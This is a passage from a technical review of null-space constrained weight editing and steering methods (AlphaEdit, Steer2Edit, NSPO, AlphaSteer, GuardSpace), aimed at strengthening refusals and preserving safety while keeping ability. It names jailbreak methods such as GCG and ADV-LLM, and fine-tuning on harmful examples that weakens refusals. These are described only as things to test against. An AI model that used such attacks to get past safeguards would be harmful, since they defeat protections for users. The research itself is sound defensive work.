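They also compared activations on mathematics problems with those on two sets of harmful prompts. The main directions of all three sets overlapped more than chance would predict, and in some cases a harmful set overlapped more with mathematics than with the other harmful set. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that safety is not linearly separable from general ability. Their activation test does not establish this, because two sets of inputs can share the same directions and still fall on opposite sides of a line, as the harmless and harmful requests did in the example above.

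Shared directions are the problem for a null-space edit, even when a line separates the inputs. The result from Ponkshe and colleagues therefore suggests that a safety edit has little room in the directions that models use most. It is weaker evidence about the little-used directions, where AlphaEdit makes its changes. They also measured the model's running vector at the last generated token, whereas AlphaEdit works with the keys that enter W.

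Other work has found safety easier to separate. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, steered three models towards or away from corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), power-seeking and self-awareness. Steering made the models comply with more harmful requests. Li and Kasneci then searched for a single direction to remove from each steering vector to restore refusals of harmful requests, while keeping the steering effect and avoiding new refusals of harmless requests. The table gives the average percentage of attacks that succeeded.

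| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Steering | 35.0 | 26.8 | 12.5 |
| Steering, known refusal direction removed | 33.6 | 18.8 | 10.8 |
| Steering, learned direction removed | 15.7 | 7.5 | 2.3 |

Removing the learned direction cancelled most or all of the damage and largely kept the intended effect. The method also worked against types of attack that were absent from its training data. This is good evidence that one disposition can be changed without making the model less safe. Removing the already known refusal direction did much less, so it is not easy to find a way to separate the intended change from the damage.

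Li and Kasneci corrected the steering vector that is added to the activations. The corresponding step in a weight edit would remove a direction from the gap R, on the output side. Their result suggests that an editor could build a cleaner target for a trait, but it does not show that a preserved set of inputs can protect safety. Their search also needed examples of harmful requests and refusals, so it protected a disposition they had named in advance.

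Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, argue that safety looks entangled partly because researchers describe the weights in the wrong coordinates. They ran harmful prompts and refusals through a model, took the main directions of the activations entering each weight matrix, and rewrote the matrix in terms of those directions. They then froze the 10% of the new coefficients that mattered most for safety and fine-tuned the rest on another task. Afterwards, 14.7% of attacks on a safety-tuned Llama-2-7B succeeded, compared with 34.0% when they froze 10% of the original weights and 53.8% when they froze nothing.

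The separation is still partial. Kim and colleagues measured how much of the activation on new safety examples and new mathematics problems fell in the frozen part. In the new coordinates, it was 53% for safety and 36% for mathematics, a ratio of 1.48, compared with 1.12 for the original weights. Much of the benefit came from choosing the right weights to freeze. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, freezing the most important original weights reduced the attack success rate from 20.8% to 9.2%. Changing coordinates reduced it further to 6.9%, but slightly lowered accuracy in mathematics.

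AlphaEdit cannot gain much from the same change of coordinates, because it already builds its projector from the main directions of the activations. Rotating the coordinates does not change the span of the preserved keys, so the null space also stays the same. A sparse autoencoder changes more, because it represents activations with a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) proves, for an idealized model of how activations arise, that such features can identify the safety directions with arbitrarily small error, while the original activations leave an error that cannot be removed. The proof supports looking for better features, but how far it applies depends on how closely real activations fit the idealized model.

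*Safety at One Shot* (2026) found that when a model trains on refusals, the gradients (the directions in which training pushes the weights) occupy only a few dimensions, and that a single refusal example nearly covers them. A safety edit may therefore need very few examples. This finding is compatible with that of Ponkshe and colleagues, because those few directions can still overlap with the ones that other abilities use.

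### Whether traits separate from each other

The evidence on personality traits is also mixed. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, had Llama 3.3 70B answer a Big Five questionnaire as 406 fictional characters. They used regression to find the direction in the activations that best predicted each trait's score. The five directions were nearly perpendicular, so each trait can be read from the activations fairly separately.

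Changing the traits separately was harder. Adding the directions to the activations shifted the model's choices between fixed statements about itself, but had limited influence on open-ended replies. A direction can predict a trait well even if the model doesn't use it to produce that trait. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) found correlated directions for traits such as agreeableness and openness. Forcing all the directions to be perpendicular made steering much less effective, apparently because some of the effect came from the part they shared.

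Overlap does not always cause large side effects. In *PERSONA* (2026), the directions for nervousness and carelessness had a correlation of 0.60, but steering for nervousness changed carelessness only 18% as much as it changed nervousness. That result comes from a single pair, but it is slightly below the typical ratio of a quarter that Hunter and colleagues found across 24 traits. The overlap also depends on the layer. *ORBIT* (2026) found pairs of attributes that were nearly perpendicular at one depth and strongly opposed at another, so editing at a different layer may only replace one side effect with another.

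Even refusals and personality, which should show on different inputs, overlap on harmful requests. *Making Your LLMs More Objective* (2026) gave three small models 12 different traits and recorded how each trait shifted their activations on 1,000 harmful prompts. Four directions accounted for roughly 80% of the variation in these shifts. Many traits evidently act through the same few directions on those prompts, so an edit to one could easily resemble an edit to another.

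Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, derive what such overlaps would mean if trait scores responded almost linearly to small changes in the activations. Subtracting one of two perpendicular trait directions can suppress that trait and keep the other. If the directions oppose each other, no amount of the second vector makes the model express both traits strongly. These results concern vectors added to activations, so even perpendicular directions would leave a null-space edit no room if the preserved conversations vary along both.

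The examples can also fail to separate two traits. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) tried to separate warmth from sycophancy by making their directions perpendicular. This gave a clearer picture of the two traits, but the region for warm, non-sycophantic replies remained mostly empty, probably because some examples written to show only one trait showed both. An editor who wants a warmer model that still tells users when they are wrong would need warm, non-sycophantic replies to build V1.

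## Applying AlphaEdit directly to refusal and truthfulness

Refusal of harmful requests should be one of the easier traits for AlphaEdit to change, because an editor can put harmful requests in the edit set and harmless ones in the preserved set. In an appendix to *Steer2Edit*, Sun, Yan and colleagues tried this and also tried to make a model more truthful. Both attempts had almost no effect. They blame the null-space constraint, but their version of AlphaEdit also differs from the original in ways that could explain the failure.

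### The experiment

For refusal, the recipe has five steps:

1. Run harmful prompts through the model and record the activations that enter W. These are the edit keys, K1.
2. Record what the MLP block returns on refusals. These are the target outputs, V1.
3. Run harmless requests from Alpaca, a collection of instructions for training assistants, and record the activations that enter W. These form the preserved set, K0.
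4. Compute the projector P from K0K0ᵀ.
5. Compute the update below and add it to W.

ΔW = RK1ᵀP(K1K1ᵀP + I)⁻¹P

This is AlphaEdit's formula without the term for earlier edits. The extra P at the end changes nothing because the update already lies in the null space. Sun and colleagues applied it at a single layer a third of the way up the model (layer 10 of 32 in both models they tested).

They measured safety as the share of harmful requests that the model refused under two jailbreaks, which are attacks designed to get past a model's refusals. GCG searches for an adversarial string of tokens to add to the request, and ADV-LLM uses a second language model trained to write such strings. Utility is the average accuracy on school mathematics, programming and commonsense questions. The results for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, in percentages, were:

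| Measure | Unedited | AlphaEdit | Steer2Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals under GCG | 70.0 | 69.6 | 95.1 |
| Refusals under ADV-LLM | 29.8 | 30.9 | 81.2 |
| Average safety | 49.9 | 50.3 | 88.2 |
| Average utility | 35.5 | 35.0 | 28.0 |

For truthfulness they used LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct and two tests of whether a model prefers true statements to false ones:

| Measure | Unedited | AlphaEdit | Steer2Edit |
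|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 40.3 | 39.9 | 53.1 |
| Expert-FACTOR | 41.5 | 40.7 | 54.2 |
| Average utility | 65.8 | 66.3 | 62.7 |

AlphaEdit's changes are too small to be meaningful. Sun and colleagues set aside about half of TruthfulQA's 817 questions to find the direction for truthfulness, so the drop from 40.3% to 39.9% on the rest is about two questions. The steady utility scores can't be credited to the constraint either, because an edit that does nothing would also leave them unchanged.

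### How Steer2Edit works

Steer2Edit begins with a steering vector. The editor has the model write replies, sorts them into two groups by whether they show the disposition, and averages each block's outputs within each group. The difference between the two averages is the steering vector v. For refusal, one group contains refusals of harmful prompts and the other contains helpful answers to Alpaca questions.

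Steer2Edit writes v into the weights instead of adding it to the activations, and treats each attention head and each MLP unit as a separate component with its own small output matrix W. The update to a component is

ΔW = λukᵀ

where u is the direction the edit writes, k determines which inputs trigger it, and λ is its strength. For an input h, the output changes by λu(kᵀh).

If the edit may change a component's output only along v, then u must be parallel to v. The constraint requires zᵀΔWh = 0 for every input h and every direction z perpendicular to v. Substituting the update gives λ(zᵀu)(kᵀh) = 0. Since kᵀh is nonzero for some input, zᵀu must be zero for every such z, so u has no component perpendicular to v.

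The theorem adds little to its assumption, because an edit that can change the output only along v must write along v. It still helps in comparing the two methods. Steer2Edit restricts what an edit can write, while AlphaEdit restricts which inputs can trigger it. Steer2Edit has no preserved set, so its edits change the output somewhat for any input where kᵀh is nonzero, even a harmless one. An editor could impose both restrictions with the update λv(Pk)ᵀ, which writes only along v and leaves the outputs for preserved keys unchanged, but Sun and colleagues did not test this.

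Sun and colleagues set k parallel to Wᵀv. The edit's effect on an input h is then proportional to vᵀWh, which measures how much the component already writes along v for that input, so a head that already responds strongly to harmful requests changes most on those requests. When they used the component's average input as k instead, safety on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat stayed at 87.9%, but utility fell to 21.8%. Choosing k well therefore limits side effects even without a null-space constraint.

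The strength λ depends on g, the cosine of the angle between v and the component's average output:

λ = sign(g) × max(|g| − ρα, 0) / (ρ(1 − α))

The settings ρ and α control how large the edit is and how many components it changes. With ρ = 0.2 and α = 0.8, which are within the ranges used for attention heads in LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, a head with g = 0.1 gets no edit and one with g = 0.3 gets an edit of strength 3.5. With these settings, most components stay unchanged.

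The edit that made LLaMA-2-7B-Chat safer also lowered its utility by 7.5 points and raised its refusal rate for requests that only look dangerous from 60.1% to 66.4%. With activation steering, the model refused 76.0% of these requests and was less safe than with the edit. Utility fell by less than one point on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where safety rose from 73.9% to 98.2%, but by 16 points on LLaMA-2-70B-Chat. In the truthfulness test, relabeling the replies with a different judge model gave a smaller gain, to 50.6%, with no loss of utility. None of these experiments tested whether the edits changed other traits.

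### Whether the constraint caused the failure

Sun and colleagues conclude that null-space constraints are "too restrictive for behavioral control". This could be true of their refusal edit. Harmful and harmless requests share most of their vocabulary and format, so their keys may overlap enough for the projector to remove nearly all of the edit.

They do not report the eigenvalue threshold, the size of the preserved set, or how much of each edit key remained after projection, so readers cannot tell whether this happened. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026) uses the length of the projected key, ‖Pk‖, to measure how far AlphaEdit can change a given fact. The same measurement on harmful prompts would show whether the projector had removed almost all of each key, which would block the edit, or almost none of it. Yang and colleagues found that AlphaEdit's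 default projector on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model in the truthfulness test, was close to the identity matrix, but a preserved set of chat requests could produce a different projector.

The choice of layer is another possible cause. AlphaEdit normally edits layers 4 to 8 of LLaMA3-8B, but this version edited only layer 10. Sun and colleagues argue that editing one MLP layer is too localized, because safety depends on many layers and on attention. This objection is to their adaptation, and it would apply equally to an edit without the projector.

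Sun and colleagues' other experiments support part of this argument. CAA, a steering method they tested, adds a vector to the residual stream at the same depth. On LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, its trade-off between safety and utility was similar to that of a method that steers every layer, so a change at that depth can affect refusals. CAA was much weaker on truthfulness. The MLP block may be a bigger problem than the depth. Steer2Edit improved safety and truthfulness much less when they restricted it to MLP units than when they restricted it to attention heads. The length of a model's reasoning did depend mainly on MLP units, but they did not try AlphaEdit on that.

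The target outputs are also weaker than AlphaEdit's. To edit a fact, AlphaEdit uses gradient descent to find a change that makes the model give the new answer. Here V1 only records what one block returned on refusals, and the procedure doesn't check that restoring this output makes the model refuse. The output may only reflect a refusal that other parts of the model produce. Also, the keys come from prompts and the target outputs from replies, so the gap R mixes the difference between refusing and complying with the difference between reading a request and writing an answer. An edit could close this gap completely and still leave the refusal rate unchanged.

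The ridge term could have shrunk the edit, as it does in the worked example with a short key. The I in the formula gives this term a weight of 1, which is lighter than AlphaEdit's default of 10, according to *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization*. But its effect also depends on the number of edit keys and their length after projection. Sun and colleagues report only one AlphaEdit result for each model. For Steer2Edit, they first tried 125 combinations of settings, then refined the best region for each model and disposition. A similar search over AlphaEdit's ridge weight and threshold might have found an edit that had an effect.

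The refusal test has a further problem that does not affect the truthfulness result. It used Llama-2-7B-Chat, and *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that AlphaEdit scored near zero when editing facts sequentially on that model, with a ridge weight of either 1 or 10, although it worked reasonably well on LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct. Sun and colleagues made a single update, so the cause may not be the same, but a failure on this model is only weak evidence that refusals are harder to edit than facts.

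An edit can also fail in the same way without a null-space constraint. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the models on examples of each desired behavior using rank-1 LoRA, which trains a very small addition to each weight matrix, but this had little effect on refusal, truthfulness or reasoning length. Fine-tuning all the weights raised the refusal rate but often greatly reduced utility.

The experiment shows that recording activations from refusals and writing them into one MLP layer with these settings is an ineffective way to make a model safer, but it does not establish that the projector is the reason.

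### The missing control

The most informative control would repeat the experiment with P replaced by the identity matrix and everything else unchanged. If the unconstrained edit also failed, the likely cause would be the layer, the target or the ridge term. If it raised the refusal rate, the constraint would explain the difference. Yang and colleagues ran this comparison for facts and found almost no difference, but nobody appears to have run it for a disposition.

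The control should be run at a range of ridge weights. Removing P keeps more of each key, which strengthens the edit, so a difference measured at only one weight could come from the strength of the edit rather than the directions it uses. With results at several weights, the editor could compare safety at equal utility, as Sun and colleagues did for the steering methods.

It would also help to measure how much of the gap R each edit closes on harmful prompts that were not used to make it. If the gap closes and the model still complies, the problem is the target or the layer. If the gap closes only without P, the projector is blocking the edit. In that case, the editor should also test harmless requests that look dangerous, because an unconstrained edit might make the model refuse those too, which would mean the constraint was preventing a real side effect along with the intended change.

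### AlphaEdit on survey opinions

Other work shows that AlphaEdit can change more than facts, at least when each edit has a subject and a definite answer. In the study by Lin and colleagues, it modestly improved agreement with experts' scores of business proposals. In *PersonaEdit*, Huang, Chen and Yen (2026) used it to make Llama 3.1 8B give the same answers as a particular person to questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans on social and political topics.

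Each edit is much like an edit to a fact. For a question about how much the person worries about becoming the victim of a terrorist attack, the key comes from the phrase "victim of a terrorist attack" and the target is the person's answer, "Worry a little". For each of 30 respondents, the researchers made 200 edits and tested the model on other questions, more than 700 for most respondents. Average accuracy on these questions rose from 33.4% to 44.7%, and accuracy improved for every respondent.

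This result suggests that AlphaEdit can instill a person's general outlook, but the model may only have learned how people usually answer surveys. GPT-5.4 mini, with no information about the respondents, scored 43.9%. The average error, which takes into account how far each wrong answer was from the right one, barely improved, from 1.073 to 1.067. To separate the two explanations, the researchers could test a model edited for one respondent on another respondent's answers. If it did equally well, it would have learned little about the individual.

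A second experiment also casts doubt on the idea of a general outlook. For each of ten respondents, the researchers made 120 edits on a single topic:

| Questions | Average change in accuracy (points) | Respondents improved | Respondents worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited | +49.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Same topic, not edited | +1.6 | 3 | 4 |
| Other topics | +3.5 | 9 | 1 |

These results again suggest that the model learned something general about answering surveys. Accuracy on other questions about the same topic changed by anywhere from a loss of 12 points to a gain of 23, while the gains on other topics were smaller but more consistent. If the edits had taught the model a respondent's views on the topic, accuracy should have risen most on the other questions about it.

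Huang, Chen and Yen also compared AlphaEdit with MEMIT, which has no projector. On Llama, AlphaEdit succeeded on 89.5% of the edited questions and MEMIT on 89.7%. AlphaEdit did slightly better when the questions were reworded, with 66.3% against 64.7%. Both methods kept average scores on tests of language and general knowledge within 0.1 points of the unedited model's. The constraint did not prevent the edits from working, but it gave little extra protection on this model. On GPT-J, AlphaEdit was slightly ahead on both counts.

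Llama's average score stayed stable after AlphaEdit edits, but its scores on individual tests changed more. Its score for judging whether sentences are grammatical rose from 69.4% to 78.3%, while its score for recognizing paraphrases fell from 69.8% to 64.4%. The study did not measure honesty, refusals or personality, so it would have missed any change in them.

### Traits and values still to be tested

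As of December 2026, no published study appears to have used a null-space constrained weight edit to change a Big Five trait, sycophancy, a social bias or a named moral value and also measured the effect on other traits. *CounterMoral* and the BehaviorBench study by Huang and colleagues made their moral edits with other methods. *Towards Effective Model Editing for LLM Personalization* (2025) also used other methods, comparing ROME, fine-tuning and several other ways of giving a model a user's preferences.

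For sycophancy, the closest work removes weights instead of adding an update. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) gives each weight in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B two scores. One predicts how much removing the weight would reduce sycophancy, and the other predicts how much it would disturb replies to neutral factual questions and ordinary instructions. The researchers remove weights that score high on the first and low on the second. They then check whether the model also becomes less likely to update its answers based on information in the prompt, a behavior they did not use to choose the weights. An AlphaEdit experiment on sycophancy would need a similar check, because a model that stops giving in to users might also stop accepting valid corrections.

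Researchers have examined spillover between social biases, but again without a null-space constraint. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) found that reducing one bias can worsen others. BiasEdit, one of the methods it covers, trains small networks to produce weight updates that make stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences equally likely. To protect other abilities, it penalizes changes in the model's predictions for neutral sentences. This penalty is more like MEMIT's than like AlphaEdit's projector, and neutral sentences do not represent the other biases an edit might affect.

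Bias edits can also fail on the inputs they target. *LFTF* (2025) applied ROME, r-ROME, MEND and MEMIT to gender bias in Llama 3.2 3B. Before editing, the model continued "The nurse smiled because" with "she" 53% of the time and "he" 2% of the time. Afterwards, the probabilities were 0% and 100%, so the edit had replaced one bias with its opposite. A null-space constraint would not have prevented this, because the nurse sentence is in the edit set. The edit would need a target that makes the two words about equally likely, whereas fact editing normally uses one that makes a single answer most likely.

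## Null-space constraints in safety training and refusal steering

Sun and colleagues' AlphaEdit experiment barely changed how often a model refused harmful requests. Other researchers have used the same kind of projector to make models refuse such requests more often, or to keep them refusing, with little loss of general ability. These researchers also target a conditional disposition, but they choose the change differently and make it elsewhere in the model.

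### Projecting each training step

*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* introduced NSPO, which adds the projector to group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method. The model writes several replies to each prompt in a safety dataset, and the safety classifier Llama Guard 4 scores them. A reply's advantage, Â, is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training raises the probability of tokens in above-average replies and lowers it for tokens in below-average ones.

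For a weight matrix W, NSPO uses the gradient

∇J = average over prompts and replies i of [ Âᵢ × (1/|yᵢ|) × Σₜ rᵢₜ ∇log π(yᵢₜ) ] × P

Here |yᵢ| is the number of tokens in reply i, and π(yᵢₜ) is the probability the model gives to the reply's t-th token. The ratio rᵢₜ is that probability divided by the probability the model gave the same token when it wrote the reply. Without the P at the end, the expression is GRPO's ordinary gradient.

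The researchers build P as AlphaEdit does, from the activations of 1,000 samples of common-sense, mathematics and code data. They discard every eigenvector with an eigenvalue above 5 × 10⁻⁴. This threshold is not directly comparable with AlphaEdit's 10⁻², because eigenvalue size depends on the number and length of the keys in K0K0ᵀ and on whether the editor sums or averages them.

Each training step is multiplied on the right by P, so neither a single step nor the sum of all steps changes the preserved outputs, apart from leakage. This assumes plain gradient descent. Adam, a widely used optimizer, rescales each entry of the gradient separately, which can give the step components outside the null space. Wang and colleagues' Adam-NSCL avoids this by projecting the step after Adam computes it.

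A projected gradient might in principle point the wrong way and make the model less safe. The researchers prove that it cannot, provided the step is small enough. Let G be the gradient of the loss, which is the training objective with its sign reversed. A small step of −ηGP changes the loss by approximately

−η⟨G, GP⟩ = −η‖GÛ‖²

where ⟨·,·⟩ multiplies two matrices entry by entry and adds up the results. The squared term cannot be negative, so the loss cannot rise. The theorem does not promise that the loss will fall, however. If the whole gradient lies in the protected directions, GÛ is zero and the model learns nothing. The same thing happens to an edit key that lies in the span of the preserved keys. Only an experiment can show how much of the gradient for refusal survives.

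### What the projector adds to safety training

The researchers trained two models on about 11,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of prompts and replies with human safety labels. The first three rows of the table give the percentage of harmful requests that got a harmful reply, so lower is better. The other rows give results on tests of ability.

| Test | Llama3-8B-Instruct, before | After NSPO | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before | After NSPO |
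|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 7.5 | 0.2 | 13.8 | 0.5 |
| SORRY-Bench | 34.2 | 16.8 | 41.9 | 19.5 |
| ALERT | 3.8 | 1.0 | 8.6 | 0.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 63.8 | 63.6 | 71.7 | 71.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 75.4 | 76.4 | 81.7 | 82.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 13.4 | 13.4 | 24.1 | 24.1 |
| AlpacaEval (following instructions) | 96.2 | 93.2 | 94.4 | 94.3 |

Both models had already been through safety training, so most of their harmful response rates started low. SORRY-Bench left the most room for improvement, and NSPO roughly halved the rate there. Some rival methods reduced it further but did more damage to the models' other abilities. For example, preference training on safety labels alone lowered Llama's SORRY-Bench rate to 14.8%, but its GSM8K score fell to 62.6%. BFPO, which trains on helpfulness as well as safety, kept GSM8K at 78.3% but left the SORRY-Bench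 rate at 29.7%.

The preserved mathematics and common-sense samples come from the same sources as two of the ability tests, GSM8K and AlpacaEval. MMLU is less similar to the preserved data, so it is better evidence that the protection generalizes.

The most useful comparison is with unconstrained GRPO, because it is NSPO with P replaced by the identity matrix. Sun and colleagues' experiment lacked this control. Unconstrained GRPO made the models safer but significantly lowered their general abilities, while NSPO made them safer and preserved those abilities. The projector therefore prevented the loss while leaving enough of the gradient for the models to learn to refuse. The NSPO paper shows this comparison only in a chart, so the exact size of the benefit is hard to state.

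GRPO normally limits side effects with a KL penalty, which grows as the model's token probabilities move away from those of the original model. With the penalty, the models kept their abilities but lost much of the gain in safety, probably because GRPO computes the penalty on replies to the training prompts. Those are the replies that should change, so the penalty pulls the model back towards its old answers. The projector comes from a separate set of prompts and does not have this effect.

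A fairer comparison would apply the KL penalty to the same 1,000 general samples that NSPO preserves. The penalty's weight also matters, and the paper gives it as 0.1 in one place and 0.001 in another. Testing one weight cannot show that every other weight would do worse. NSPO was faster on Llama, taking 85 seconds per training step compared with 108 seconds for the KL penalty.

### A larger preserved set

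The researchers report that increasing the preserved set from about 500 samples to 2,000 improved general ability and weakened safety. This is what one would expect if a larger set leaves a smaller null space. The individual scores in their appendix, for Qwen, follow the pattern only loosely. Averaging them gives:

| Samples in the preserved set | Harmful replies, average of six tests (%) | Ability, average of seven tests (%) |
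|---|---|---|
| 512 | 4.1 | 58.8 |
| 1,024 | 4.9 | 59.3 |
| 1,536 | 4.8 | 59.4 |
| 2,048 | 4.5 | 59.2 |

Nearly all the change occurs between 512 and 1,024 samples. Above 1,024 samples, the harmful rate falls slightly, contrary to the stated trend. The differences are small enough to be noise, especially since one of the six safety tests has only 100 prompts.

The eigenvalue threshold had a more regular effect, though also a small one. Raising it a hundredfold, from 0.0005 to 0.05, lowered the average harmful rate from 4.7% to 4.2% and average ability from 59.3% to 59.1%. For refusal, choosing between a broad preserved set and a narrow one therefore seems to involve a much smaller tradeoff than it probably would for a pervasive trait.

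The kind of data in the preserved set also mattered little. Qwen scored 83.2% on GSM8K with a projector built only from code and 82.9% with one built only from mathematics. Code and mathematics may share most of their directions, or safety training may have posed little risk to Qwen's mathematics even without a projector. AlpacaEval scores varied more, from 92.4% with code alone to 94.4% with all three kinds of data, so a preserved set may more easily fail to protect general conversation.

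### A map that vanishes on harmless prompts

Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, applied the constraint to activation steering. Ordinary steering towards refusal adds the same vector r to the model's running vector h, whatever the prompt. The model then refuses harmless requests as well. AlphaSteer instead adds a vector that depends on h:

h′ = h + λΔh

The matrix Δ should return zero for harmless prompts and r for harmful ones, and λ sets the strength. AlphaSteer applies Δ at several middle layers during inference and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

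For each of those layers, the method has three steps:

1. Find r. From 720 harmful prompts, take the average activation for those the model refused and subtract the average for those it answered. Both groups are harmful, so r should represent refusal more than the subject of the request.
2. Build P from the activations of about 14,000 harmless prompts, most of them from Alpaca. Instead of a fixed eigenvalue threshold, keep the 60% of directions with the smallest eigenvalues.
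3. Take the activations of 2,000 harmful prompts as the columns of a matrix H, and let R consist of repeated copies of r. Solve for the Δ that brings ΔH as close as possible to R, with a ridge term of weight α.

The solution is

Δ = RHᵀP(PHHᵀP + αP)⁺

where ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, which stands in for the inverse when a matrix has none. Apart from the ridge weight, this is AlphaEdit's solution, with H in place of the edit keys K1 and copies of r in place of the gap R. Like AlphaEdit, AlphaSteer computes its change in closed form, without any training steps.

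Sheng and colleagues tested it with seven kinds of jailbreak on 100 harmful questions. The prompts behind Δ included none of these attacks. This matters because P leaves about 2,458 directions free, enough for a linear map to fit almost any outputs on 2,000 training prompts. Utility is the average of four scores: the share of harmless XSTest questions that the model answered, its win rate on AlpacaEval (set to 50% for the unsteered model), and its accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems. In percentages:

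| Model | Attacks refused, no steering | Same r for every prompt | AlphaSteer | Utility, no steering | Same r for every prompt | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0 | 100 | 91.9 | 67.1 | 29.1 | 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.6 | 100 | 97.3 | 77.6 | 19.7 | 75.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 24.7 | 99.4 | 98.2 | 63.8 | 2.4 | 62.4 |

The two Llama averages are slightly lower than the individual results imply (49.4% and 92.7%), but this does not affect the comparison. The choice of judge matters more, because GPT-4o, which produced these figures, counted a reply as safe only if it explicitly refused. By Llama Guard 3's standard, 71.0% of the unsteered Llama's replies were already safe, but AlphaSteer still came out ahead, at 99.3%.

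Llama answered 92.4% of harmless XSTest questions without steering, 4.0% when r was added to every prompt, and 91.2% with AlphaSteer. This is the best evidence from any of the null-space studies of refusal that the model did not simply become more reluctant to answer.

### How tight the constraint can be

Adding r to every prompt is not a clean control, because it removes both the projector and the learned map. A test of different null-space sizes on Llama, whose running vector has 4,096 entries, comes closer:

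| Directions left free | Directions blocked | Attacks refused (%) | Utility (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3,686 | 81.8 | 67.4 |
| 30% | 2,867 | 92.4 | 67.3 |
| 60% | 1,638 | 91.9 | 67.3 |
| 90% | 410 | 97.9 | 63.4 |
| 99% | 41 | 98.8 | 42.1 |

In the last row, the map is almost unconstrained and utility is 25 points lower than in the standard setting, so the map needs the constraint to avoid affecting harmless prompts. In the first row, the projector blocks nine-tenths of all directions, yet the model refuses 81.8% of attacks, compared with 48.0% without steering.

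At least for refusal, this is strong evidence against Sun and colleagues' view that null-space constraints are too restrictive for controlling behavior. It also complicates Ponkshe and colleagues' finding that safety and general ability share their main directions, because the directions that harmless prompts use least still carry enough information to identify most attacks.

Sheng and colleagues also measured how well the preserved set covered new harmless prompts. Depending on the layer, 95.9% to 99.3% of the squared length of these prompts' activations fell in the blocked directions. The free part of such an activation, s in the earlier formulas, is therefore only about 0.08 to 0.2 times as long as the whole activation, but a large enough Δ could still disturb the reply.

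AlphaSteer's coverage depended heavily on the size of the preserved set. With 3,000 harmless prompts instead of 14,000, utility fell from 67.3% to 52.9%, though the model refused attacks just as well. NSPO was not as sensitive to sample size, perhaps because each of its samples supplies many tokens, whereas AlphaSteer uses only the last token of each prompt.

The number of harmless prompts mattered more than their kind. After the researchers removed all the mathematics from the harmless set, Llama's GSM8K score stayed at 84%, and Qwen's fell from 95% to 91%. A rival method, CAST, adds a refusal vector only when a prompt's activation passes a similarity test for harmfulness. In the same experiments, it scored zero on mathematics with all three models because the test flagged the mathematics problems as harmful. A method can therefore misclassify harmless prompts even if they are separable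 from harmful ones.

*DNAlign* (Dang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also steers a model without changing its weights, but its projector gives a weaker guarantee. As the model writes, the method searches for a signal that raises a predicted human-preference score, removes from it the main directions that neutral prompts use, and adds the rest to the model's internal state. The projector acts on this signal, which remains nonzero for a harmless prompt. AlphaSteer's projector instead acts on the prompt's activation, so a harmless prompt produces an addition close to zero.

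The results are consistent with this. On SHP, the dataset that supplied the neutral prompts, DNAlign raised Vicuna-7B's average preference score from 0.39 to 1.08. The new replies were better by the scoring model's measure, but the increase also shows that DNAlign changed them.

### Preserving refusals while training for something else

Fine-tuning a safe model for an unrelated task can weaken its refusals. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, address this with GuardSpace, which reverses the roles of the two sets. The model learns the task, and the preserved set consists of harmful prompts, to protect its disposition to refuse them.

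GuardSpace builds on LoRA, which freezes W and trains a small addition BA, the product of two thin matrices. It makes two changes. First, it uses activations from harmful prompts to split W into parts that matter more or less for those prompts. It freezes the parts that matter most and starts B and A from the 128 that matter least. Second, it places a projector after the addition, so the layer computes

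(W′ + BAP) × key

where W′ is W minus the starting value of BAP, so the model begins with its original behavior. P removes the directions that harmful prompts use. For a key in the preserved set, BAP returns zero however B and A change during training, and the model's response to the harmful prompt should stay as it was.

The main experiments were deliberately hostile, with harmful examples making up 10% of the 1,000 training examples. A moderation classifier then measured the percentage of harmful replies to new malicious prompts:

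| Model and task | Harmful replies before training (%) | After LoRA | After GuardSpace | Task accuracy, LoRA (%) | Task accuracy, GuardSpace (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, review sentiment | 2.4 | 48.0 | 1.2 | 94.5 | 95.6 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, news topics | 2.4 | 17.6 | 2.4 | 84.3 | 85.6 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, GSM8K | 2.4 | 56.0 | 3.6 | 23.8 | 28.0 |
| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct, GSM8K | 4.8 | 30.0 | 3.2 | 66.4 | 65.4 |
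| Gemma-2-9B-IT, GSM8K | 2.0 | 50.0 | 2.8 | 69.8 | 70.2 |

The projector accounts for nearly all of the protection. On Llama with GSM8K, removing it raised harmful replies from 3.6% to 52.0% and left task accuracy almost unchanged, at 28.6%. Removing the special starting point instead raised harmful replies only to 5.2%. No other experiment on a disposition isolates the projector's effect so clearly.

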